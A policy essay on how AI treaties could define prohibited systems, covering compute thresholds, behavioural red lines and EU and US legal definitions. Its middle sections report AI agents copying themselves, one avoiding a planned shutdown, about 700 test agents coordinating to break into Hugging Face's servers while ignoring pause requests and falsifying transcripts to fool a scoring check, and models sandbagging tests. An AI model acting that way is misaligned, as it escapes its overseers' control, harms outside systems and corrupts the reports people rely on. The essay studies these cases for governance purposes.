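
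### Students and their teachers

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a loophole in any regulation that only requires developers to report large models. A developer could train a model above the threshold, use it as an "incognito" teacher to train a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one, never releasing the teacher. Something close to this is already ordinary commercial practice. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models, and had not released Behemoth when the smaller models came out.

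They propose two rules. One would cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however little compute the student itself used. The other would lower the threshold for students by the same factor that distillation saves in compute, so a cap of 10²⁴ would become 10²³ if distillation saved tenfold. They would apply the same correction to two techniques from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a student learns from a teacher but can surpass it, and one experiment needed almost ten times fewer training steps. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier trained agents to speed up the training of a new one, saving 10- to 15-fold when the aim is to match the old agent and two- to fivefold when the aim is to beat it.

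Under a treaty ban the incognito teacher would itself be illegal, so the problem would be detecting it. The ban would still leave a gap for teachers trained before the treaty, teachers in states that did not join, and models anyone can download. A rule that bans their students would close this gap but would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to establish where a developer's training data came from. Data is harder to trace than thousands of chips, which show up in power bills and delivery records, since the 1,000 examples that were enough in the research cited by Bengio and colleagues would fit in an email attachment.

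The rule would also need to exempt some models that learn from larger ones. A ban on all of them would cover almost any new language model, because text written by AI models is all over the internet. It could also cover a modest spelling-correction program trained on the output of a very large model.

Lowering the cap to 10²³ for distilled models means inspectors need not measure the teacher model's compute, but they still need to know whether a model was distilled. The evidence for the tenfold correction is also weak. In the examples that Pistillo and Villalobos collect, the compute saving ranges from about 2.5-fold to 50-fold, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure it. Epoch AI's post gives another example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

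Model expansion is easier to handle. A developer adds new untrained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a trained model, then trains the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it already works. Reported compute savings range from 20 to 76 per cent, so an expanded model is equivalent to one trained from scratch with at most about four times the officially counted compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the compute for both stages and cut the threshold for expanded models to a half or a fifth of its usual level. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 5 × 10²³ or 2 × 10²³. A counting rule is mostly enough here, because the saving is bounded and both stages involve training on chips that an inspector can check.

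### Synthetic data and reward models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text or exercises that another model has produced. Generating this data uses compute. Epoch AI's writers estimate that for Microsoft's phi-4 it used about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which they call an extreme case. The EU's rules count this compute, but the American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 did not.

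Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would be sensible, but it would miss most of what makes the data useful. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote training material for phi-4. As with distillation, phi-4 benefits from the compute someone else used to train the stronger model, and generating the text takes only a small fraction of that amount. A developer who buys synthetic data from another company may not know how much compute went into it.

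It is also unclear which uses of other models should count toward the threshold. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build whole practice environments, including the tasks and marking schemes. Some developers use models to grade and filter text written by people. Many also train separate reward models, which score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning and strongly influence what it learns. A treaty could list all of these uses and add up their FLOP. But the list would be out of date as soon as developers found another way for one model to help train another, and the threshold's meaning would then drift, which the counting rule was supposed to prevent.

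### Compute spent after training

Inference scaling is the hardest of these problems for a training threshold, because it needs no extra training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in the compute a model uses on a task is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 factors of ten, making it comparable to a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. On that estimate, inference scaling alone could exceed a hundredfold safety margin.

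Two things limit the effect. First, many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer a question usually replaces about a 100-fold increase in training compute, and that only mathematics and coding keep improving much beyond that. Second, the user pays for the extra compute again with every answer. A company with millions of customers may find this unattractive, but a government that wants a few very good answers to a military question may accept the cost. Ord points out that users can reserve very large increases for a small number of important tasks.

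Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually large amount of inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. Their worked example shows how rough the conversion is. They take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and raise its inference compute from the normal 10¹¹ FLOP per request to 10¹⁵. They count this as an increase of three factors of ten, when it is four, and arrive at an adjusted total of 10²⁶ FLOP. By Ord's rule, the adjusted total would be about six times larger than theirs. An error of that size wouldn't matter if the total served only as a warning, but it would matter a great deal if it decided whether a model was legal.

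Ord's more basic objection is that a training threshold sorts dangerous models from harmless ones by looking at the model alone. Once inference counts, a model that is legal when it answers in a second can become illegal when it thinks for a day. Inspectors would have to watch everyone who runs the model, for as long as copies exist. As a partial remedy, he suggests keeping a high threshold for models in general and setting a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to make good use of long inference. The rule would still apply to the model rather than to its use, but someone would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and by 2026 nearly all of them might well do so.

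Monitoring inference directly may be possible in some settings. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on the use of models. It found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. This weakness may be tolerable in national regulation, but it matters more for a treaty, whose rules have to bind states.

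Some improvements don't show up in any count of training compute. Epoch AI's post gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic connected its model to databases and programming tools. This design made the model much better at writing software without additional training. To cover such gains, a treaty would need a term that describes what the whole system can do.

### Hooker's objection and the first-filter defence

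*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then headed the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also notes that no model deployed at the time met the American threshold. She concludes that officials were preparing for imagined future models and neglecting the harms of current ones.

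Heim and Koessler, who want a threshold only as a first filter, reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Under the EU's rules, for instance, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and says it needs a mechanism for updates.

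The article also contains some of the best evidence for Hooker's view. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Other abilities appeared at other scales, though some researchers think these jumps partly reflect how the tests are scored. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Heim and Koessler would cover such models with other rules, and note that biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models.

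The defenders of compute thresholds have the stronger argument when it comes to reporting laws. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and testing, and the regulator has other ways to find a dangerous model below it. But when the threshold is itself the ban, the developer of the harmless model loses the model, and the dangerous one is legal. The first-filter argument therefore isn't enough to defend a ban. Scher and colleagues' argument for setting a cautious limit under uncertainty is a better defence. Hooker's point about unpredictable abilities supports that argument, though she did not intend it to.

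Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree more about the need to keep them up to date. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, calls for dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. As a developer, Cohere has an interest in how regulators set thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and says policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change its value.

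Proposals differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 exceeding 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and warns that governments may struggle to oversee so many. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold. Under the formula at the start of this section, parties to a ban would lower theirs. Parties that agreed on every measurement could still disagree on the direction, because some would be trying to hold capability constant and others to keep the number of inspections manageable.

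A treaty could fix a level of capability and let the FLOP figure adjust automatically. A limit on "effective compute" would do this by counting the compute a model would have needed with the methods of some reference year. A May 2024 draft of a California bill took this approach, covering any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The legislature's final text used plain numbers instead. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Experts disagree on which test of performance to use, and nobody can measure the result until after training. A treaty could instead divide its cap by a fixed factor each year, but the parties would have to choose that factor in advance. After three years, a cap divided by sixty each year would be 8,000 times lower than one divided by three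 each year.

### Whether the gains will slow

Efficiency gains must slow down at some point, because if they continued at a factor of three a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a single operation in about fifty years. At a factor of sixty a year, that would happen in under fourteen years. But the slowdown could come long after a treaty had stopped working.

The data so far show little sign that efficiency gains are shrinking. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose in a roughly straight line up to late 2025. They caution that their forecast does not account for what drives the trend, so it would miss a slowdown in those drivers. Rising compute also contributed to the increase, so capability could have risen steadily even if efficiency gains were already shrinking.

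There are better reasons to expect the very high catch-up rates to fall. According to Epoch AI's post, compute for reasoning training started as a small share of total training compute and was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as developers' total compute budgets. If the move to reasoning models produced much of the sixtyfold figure, some of that gain was a one-time effect.

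A shortage of training data could make compute thresholds less meaningful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that developers will have used all public text written by people by some point between 2026 and 2032. Bigger pre-training runs would then be less rewarding, and companies would have more reason to look for efficiency elsewhere. Something similar seems to have happened already. Ord describes reports from late 2024 that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest improvements, just as OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and progress continued through reasoning methods that training thresholds measure badly.

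AI systems that do AI research could speed up the search for better methods, and Ho and colleagues have designed a way to detect this. A ban could slow the search, because researchers could no longer try out their ideas on ever larger runs, as they could in the years that every estimate of *g* comes from. Nobody has measured how fast methods improve when the largest permitted run stays the same size.

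For a tenfold margin to last ten years, *g* would have to fall to about 1.26. At 1.8, the low end of the 2024 estimate's confidence interval, the margin lasts a little under four years.

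## What tests of AI systems show about behavioural definitions

Drafters could prohibit the dangerous behaviour itself instead of repeatedly updating a compute threshold. A ban on AI that copies itself, for example, would apply equally to large and small models. But somebody would then have to find out whether a given system can copy itself, and researchers who have tried to test for such behaviour disagree about what counts.

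### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024 IDAIS, the series of scientists' meetings, published a list of red lines agreed in Beijing. The signatories wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". They also wanted no system to be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other red lines. The remaining red lines cover power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that cause serious losses.

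The lines on copying, improvement and deception prohibit an ability, even if the system never uses it. Inspectors therefore have to test for that ability in advance.

Each of these prohibitions has a fairly clear meaning for a single model. A model copies itself if it moves its weights (the numbers set in training) to another machine and starts them running. It improves itself if it changes those weights or trains a better successor, and it deceives its overseers if it misleads the people who test it. But developers now build agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a command line, by ordinary software called scaffolding. An agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and plans again. Many agents can run at once on the same model, often on the computers of a company that neither wrote the scaffolding nor chose the task.

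### Three tests of copying

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested agents built on two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They told each agent to replicate itself on the local device and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine out of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

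A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each and found that 11 could replicate themselves. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose from 10 per cent of trials at that size to 70 per cent at 123 billion parameters.

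OpenAI and Google had reached the opposite conclusion about their own, stronger models. They had tested individual skills needed for replication, found that the models managed few of them, and reported minimal risk. Pan and colleagues object that the companies published too little about their scaffolding for anyone to repeat the work. They also argue that attempting a whole replication is a better test than checking separate skills. That seems right, but they ran their own test under easy conditions. In the first study, the agent started in a folder that already held its own code and weights, so it didn't have to steal them.

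It is also unclear whether those agents crossed the Beijing line. The researchers approved the copying, since they ordered it, but did not assist. The agents crossed the line if a permitted copy needs both approval and assistance, but not if the line forbids only copies made with neither. More trials would not settle which reading is right, because the ambiguity is in the line's use of "and".

The third test comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute, and keeping access to it. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations.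 By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages and struggled with the later ones, and a real attempt would require completing every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

An average test score can differ widely from the ability that a treaty would prohibit. If a model passes each of four stages of a task 60 per cent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, of attempts. If its pass rate per stage rises by half, to 90 per cent, it completes all four in about 66 per cent of attempts, roughly five times as often. Drafters who set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the ban begins, would have to decide whether it applies to the average score per stage or to the rate of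 completing all four.

AISI has not settled on one meaning either. Its report describes self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without an explicit prompt, which would exclude every Fudan trial that began with an order. Another AISI text on the same results describes copies that can replicate across the internet, which would exclude a copy made on the same machine. The choice of definition affects the findings. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without instruction. AISI, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The two findings are compatible only if "spontaneously" excludes behaviour in a scenario that researchers set up to test for it.

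Developers' own safety frameworks are no more stable. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described the three detailed frameworks then in existence, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed autonomous replication among the dangers they addressed. OpenAI had placed it among its critical risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published less than eight months later, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moves autonomous replication to a "research category", for areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, but a treaty that borrowed its definition of replication from OpenAI's framework would have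 had to follow a change made by the company rather than by any government.

### Copies of a hosted model

Most users access the leading commercial models through the developer's servers and do not have a copy of the weights. If an agent running on such a model started ten more agents on the same servers, Pan and colleagues would not call this replication. They excluded hosted models from their experiments because such a copy still depends on the developer's server, and turning that server off stops both the original and the copy.

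Under the Beijing wording, by contrast, ten new agents are arguably ten "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", and the agent that created them has crossed the line if no person approved each one. On that reading, ordinary business software would cross the line routinely, because hosting companies automatically add copies of a model when demand rises and many agents hand parts of a job to helper agents.

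Pan and colleagues' reading also has a gap. An agent could open accounts with several hosting companies and start a helper on each. No weights would have moved, but the customer who started the agent could no longer stop all of its helpers, and no single host would see more than a few of them. For a treaty about loss of control, whether somebody can still find and stop every copy probably matters more than whether weights have moved. A host can find and stop the copies on its own servers if it knows which ones belong together.

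### Seven hundred agents or one system

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and over the following days agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

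METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

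Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that "one or two agents" were responsible. The attackers could also be counted by model, which gives a much smaller number. Almost all the agents ran on two models, about 95 per cent on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. A treaty that forbids "an AI system" to do something therefore has to specify whether "system" means an agent or a model.

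| If a "system" is | The attack involved | An order to shut down the system would stop |
|---|---|---|
| One running agent | About 700 systems | One agent, while the others continue |
| One trained model | Two systems | Every use of that model, including by uninvolved customers |
| All agents sharing one message board | One system | The 700 attackers and about 500 others |

The shutdown column matters because scientists have already proposed such an order. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that an early IDAIS statement recommended red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate termination of an AI system, "including all copies". Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, could be withdrawn because some agents misbehaved in a company's test.

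Counting the whole group as one system has problems too. OpenAI called it a "complex and amorphous collective of agents" and noted that agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. It is just as hard to say when the system starts and ends. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which took over the research and directed others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model used access material left by earlier agents to obtain administrator rights. It is unclear whether that model had joined the system or merely benefited from it.

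Drafters could avoid having to decide how many systems are involved by making the operator responsible for everything it runs. OpenAI launched all 700 agents, so it would be responsible for them whether they counted as one system or many. This rule would be harder to apply if agents from several companies, working for different customers, found one another in the same way.

### Improvement and deception in a group

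The July agents also show how hard it is to define self-improvement. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and OpenAI wrote that pooling their work amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Their weights did not change, so if the system is only its weights, it did not improve. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation company Apollo Research, use a wider definition, in which an AI system also includes its retrieval databases and certain prompts. On that definition, agents that record discoveries for later use are changing the system without approval, but so is an office assistant that saves a note about its user's preferred date format.

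Better scaffolding, the software surrounding a model, also makes AI systems more capable. Claude Code is one example. On a standard set of software engineering problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolding of late 2024 increased average success by almost 40 per cent over the best models with minimal scaffolding. An agent that rewrote its own scaffolding might gain as much. A prohibition written for models that retrain themselves would not cover that agent, while one that covered every change to scaffolding would require a person to approve thousands of small edits.

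Deception is difficult to test for even in a single model. AISI found that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, though in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. AISI accepts that its monitors could have missed some instances. They had particular trouble telling sandbagging from honest mistakes, which become more common as tasks get harder. Under a treaty that prohibits deception, inspectors would have to make that distinction for the most capable systems on the hardest tasks.

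In the Hugging Face incident, METR estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries about what the agent had done. All the cases it found were small trials. The agents were preparing to fool an automated check that OpenAI had not switched on. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have believed that its models could solve break-in tasks they had not solved. The Beijing line covers anything that makes designers misunderstand a system's capability, so its wording would cover this, but the signatories were presumably worried about models that look weaker than they are. The word "consistently" is also hard to apply to a group, because many agents might each falsify one record without any of them doing so consistently.

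### Tests that wear out first

The phrase "able to copy itself" could stay meaningful for a century, but a test for that ability may be useful for only a few years. A benchmark can separate a more dangerous system from a less dangerous one only while scores fall between the bottom and the top of its scale. The best score on RepliBench rose by about 55 percentage points between early 2023 and summer 2025, and at that rate it would reach 100 per cent during 2027. Scores rarely rise so steadily, and the last few tasks may be especially hard, but a treaty that took three years to negotiate could easily come into force with a test that every leading model passed.

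Some of AISI's other comparisons are already much less useful as thresholds. On its open-ended biology questions, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent. Models scored well below that in 2022, first passed it in early 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60 per cent, or a score of about 61 per cent. A ban on models that "outperform experts" on this test would have applied to frontier models from 2024, and after that the comparison with experts would have done little to identify the most dangerous ones. Software tasks that take a person at least an hour remained useful as a threshold a little longer. The best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of them in late 2023 and over 40 per cent by mid-2025.

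Replacing an outdated test means choosing the threshold again, because 60 per cent on an old benchmark is not equivalent to 60 per cent on a harder one. The common scale that Ho and colleagues built for benchmarks could help to convert scores between the two, provided enough models had been tested on both. But that scale measures general capability, which might not reliably predict a model's skill at replication. If the parties had to approve each conversion, updating the test would take as long as updating a compute threshold.

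Tests can fail in other ways before models reach the top score. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the specified route, so a score close to 100 per cent would be evidence of cheating. The agents also found and studied a paper that the developers had published describing the test. Keeping the test secret would have prevented this, but states are unlikely to accept a ban that depends on a test they cannot examine.

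Inspectors may also need AI to help them read the results. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only a few weeks, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found errors in their work and could not rule out deliberate deception. The test itself was also unsafe. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and this testing led to the attack. An international inspectorate that tested for dangerous abilities would need much better containment than OpenAI had.

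AISI's reassurance about real-world replication is also out of date. In 2025, models struggled most with moving onto new computers and keeping access to them. In July 2026, agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They were trying to pass a test, not copy themselves, so this doesn't show that they could have completed a replication. But it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking they couldn't.

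### What "loss of control" covers

Many of those who worry about copying and deception do so because these could lead to a loss of control over AI, so a treaty might prohibit loss of control directly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the scientists' latest statement warning of it. However, Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some writers reserve the term for AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The International AI Safety Report's definition implies that humans have no clear way to regain control, but the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not.

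The Hugging Face incident meets some of these definitions but not others. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers an AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so the incident qualifies. Read literally, it also covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, began stopping the agents the same day and later isolated the research model's weights, so by that definition it never lost control. A 2025 IDAIS statement from Shanghai refers to "one or more" systems outside "anyone's control", which solves the counting problem but excludes an AI that a thief controls.

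Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They classify each event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A "deviation" costs less than the amount US agencies use to identify a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They say these boundaries are not exact. The scheme has a drawback for a prohibition, because no one could enforce it after a strict loss of control, but it does describe what happens to people and makes no assumptions about how the AI works.

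### Prohibiting outcomes instead

People who favour behavioural bans can reply that words such as "copy", "improve" and "system" cause the trouble, and that drafters should prohibit outcomes instead. Bennett Moses's braking rule, which requires a car to stop within a set distance, works this way. A treaty could forbid states to let AI enter a computer without the owner's authorisation, or to run AI that they can no longer shut down. Both bans would apply to a single model, a swarm of agents, or something not yet invented.

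The reply works well for self-replication. The Fudan trials would be lawful, since the copies ran on the researchers' own machines. A hosted agent could also lawfully start ten helpers, as long as somebody could stop them. The attack on Hugging Face would be a breach however many systems took part, and investigators could establish the breach from the victim's records. An agent that honestly rented a server and copied itself there would not have entered any computer without permission, but it would breach the shutdown rule if its operator could not turn the copy off.

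The shutdown rule needs to specify who must be able to shut down which copies of a system. Meta cannot stop the copies of Llama 3.1 that other people have downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would ban all openly released models. If the rule instead required operators to be able to shut down the copies they run, a hobbyist could still use one of these models on a home computer. Inspectors could test compliance by asking an operator to stop every copy within an hour and then looking for any that remained. The rule against unauthorised entry is less useful for prevention. A government can use it to identify a violation after a break-in, but to prevent the first one, it needs tests to judge which systems are capable of breaking in.

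Outcome wording is much weaker against deception, because the outcome is that an inspector believes something false without knowing it. Drafters could prohibit false records, which would cover the altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. But that ban would not cover sandbagging, because a sandbagging model leaves an accurate record of a poor performance, and the inspector is still wrong about what the model can do.

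It is hard even to say which outcome a ban on self-improvement should prohibit. To enforce a ban on systems more capable than any that people have approved, inspectors would need a capability test, and such tests stop being useful over time. If the treaty instead prohibited the harm that such a system eventually does, the ban would take effect too late. The remaining option is to require a person's signature before any new version runs. Inspectors could check signatures under almost any technology, but they could not easily tell whether the person who signed had understood the changes.

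## What happened to AI definitions in laws, conventions and negotiations

Governments have been writing definitions of AI into laws and agreements since 2019, and they have already revised several. They revised some because the technology had changed, and others because the wording was poor from the start or a new government disliked the rule.

### The European list of techniques

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 listed three groups of AI techniques: machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The Commission expected the list to go out of date, so the draft let the Commission amend it without a new law as the market and the technology changed. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, cut the statistical methods. The European Parliament's version of June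 2023 had no list and stayed close to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final Act also has no list and stays close to the OECD definition, so the Commission never had the chance to use its proposed power.

The list failed because it covered too much ordinary software and because governments wanted a definition that other countries shared. Nobody had invented a technique that it missed. The power to update the list was meant for adding new techniques similar to those already listed, so it would not have helped much.

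New technology did make another part of the draft outdated. The 2021 text sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, but a large language model has no single intended purpose. Member governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, but the question became urgent only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the draft appeared. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and in December the negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models. They could fix the gap fairly easily because the law was still a draft, whereas the parties to a treaty signed in 2021 would have had to amend it.

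### The 10²⁵ presumption

The EU AI Act combines a definition that changes with the technology and a fixed compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Since capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

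Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The drafters therefore foresaw the main reasons the thresholds would become outdated. They also chose a quick procedure, the delegated act. The Commission writes the change, and it takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six.

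The Commission can move faster still on questions that the Act leaves open. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which companies have to comply, including those that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it cannot find out how much compute that was and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

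One third is more than twice the 15 per cent that Pistillo and Villalobos propose. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly improved its model's mathematics, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that work, it would have fallen below the one-third threshold. The guidelines also set 10²³ FLOP as the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose, whereas a consultation paper published three months earlier had suggested 10²². The guidelines were not binding, so the Commission could raise the number tenfold even though the technology had not changed that much in three months.

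### Three years at the same number

The 10²⁵ threshold has been harder to change. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites press reports of an internal note, reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

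Article 51 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ in early September 2026, and it appears not to have changed by late November. The threshold has had practical consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine providers of general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

By then there were reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If that continued, a developer whose training run just reached 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would have been using about forty times as much by August 2026. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP was no longer among the most advanced, so on the Act's own definition there was a good case for raising the threshold, whatever motives France and Germany had. But training methods had also improved. If efficiency tripled each year, 10²⁵ FLOP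 in August 2026 could achieve what had taken nearly 2 × 10²⁶ when negotiators chose the number, so a legislator worried about a fixed level of danger would have lowered the threshold.

A ban could not use the EU's moving definition or a threshold tied to the largest existing model, because each violation would make the ban more permissive.

### What the legislature changed instead

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, as the first substantive amendment to the Act. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, so the legislative process took about eight months. The Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems and kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

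The Omnibus also added two prohibited practices, aimed at AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The original prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet, had applied only since February 2025, so the list of banned purposes needed additions within eighteen months. Technical change only partly explains the additions. People were already making intimate images with AI before the Act became law, so its drafters could have listed the practice. Other laws also covered some of the same conduct.

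How quickly a definition is updated depends on what the parties want as well as on the procedure. The Commission could change the 10²⁵ threshold on its own initiative but did not. The legislative process is much slower, yet it produced a new law in eight months because a majority wanted one.

The postponement came from a similar difficulty. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. According to Legal 500, the Omnibus attributes the postponement to the late arrival of those standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Bennett Moses advises writing general law and letting experts fill in the details. This keeps the legal text from becoming outdated, but companies still have to wait for the details.

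### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued and before the thresholds had become obsolete.

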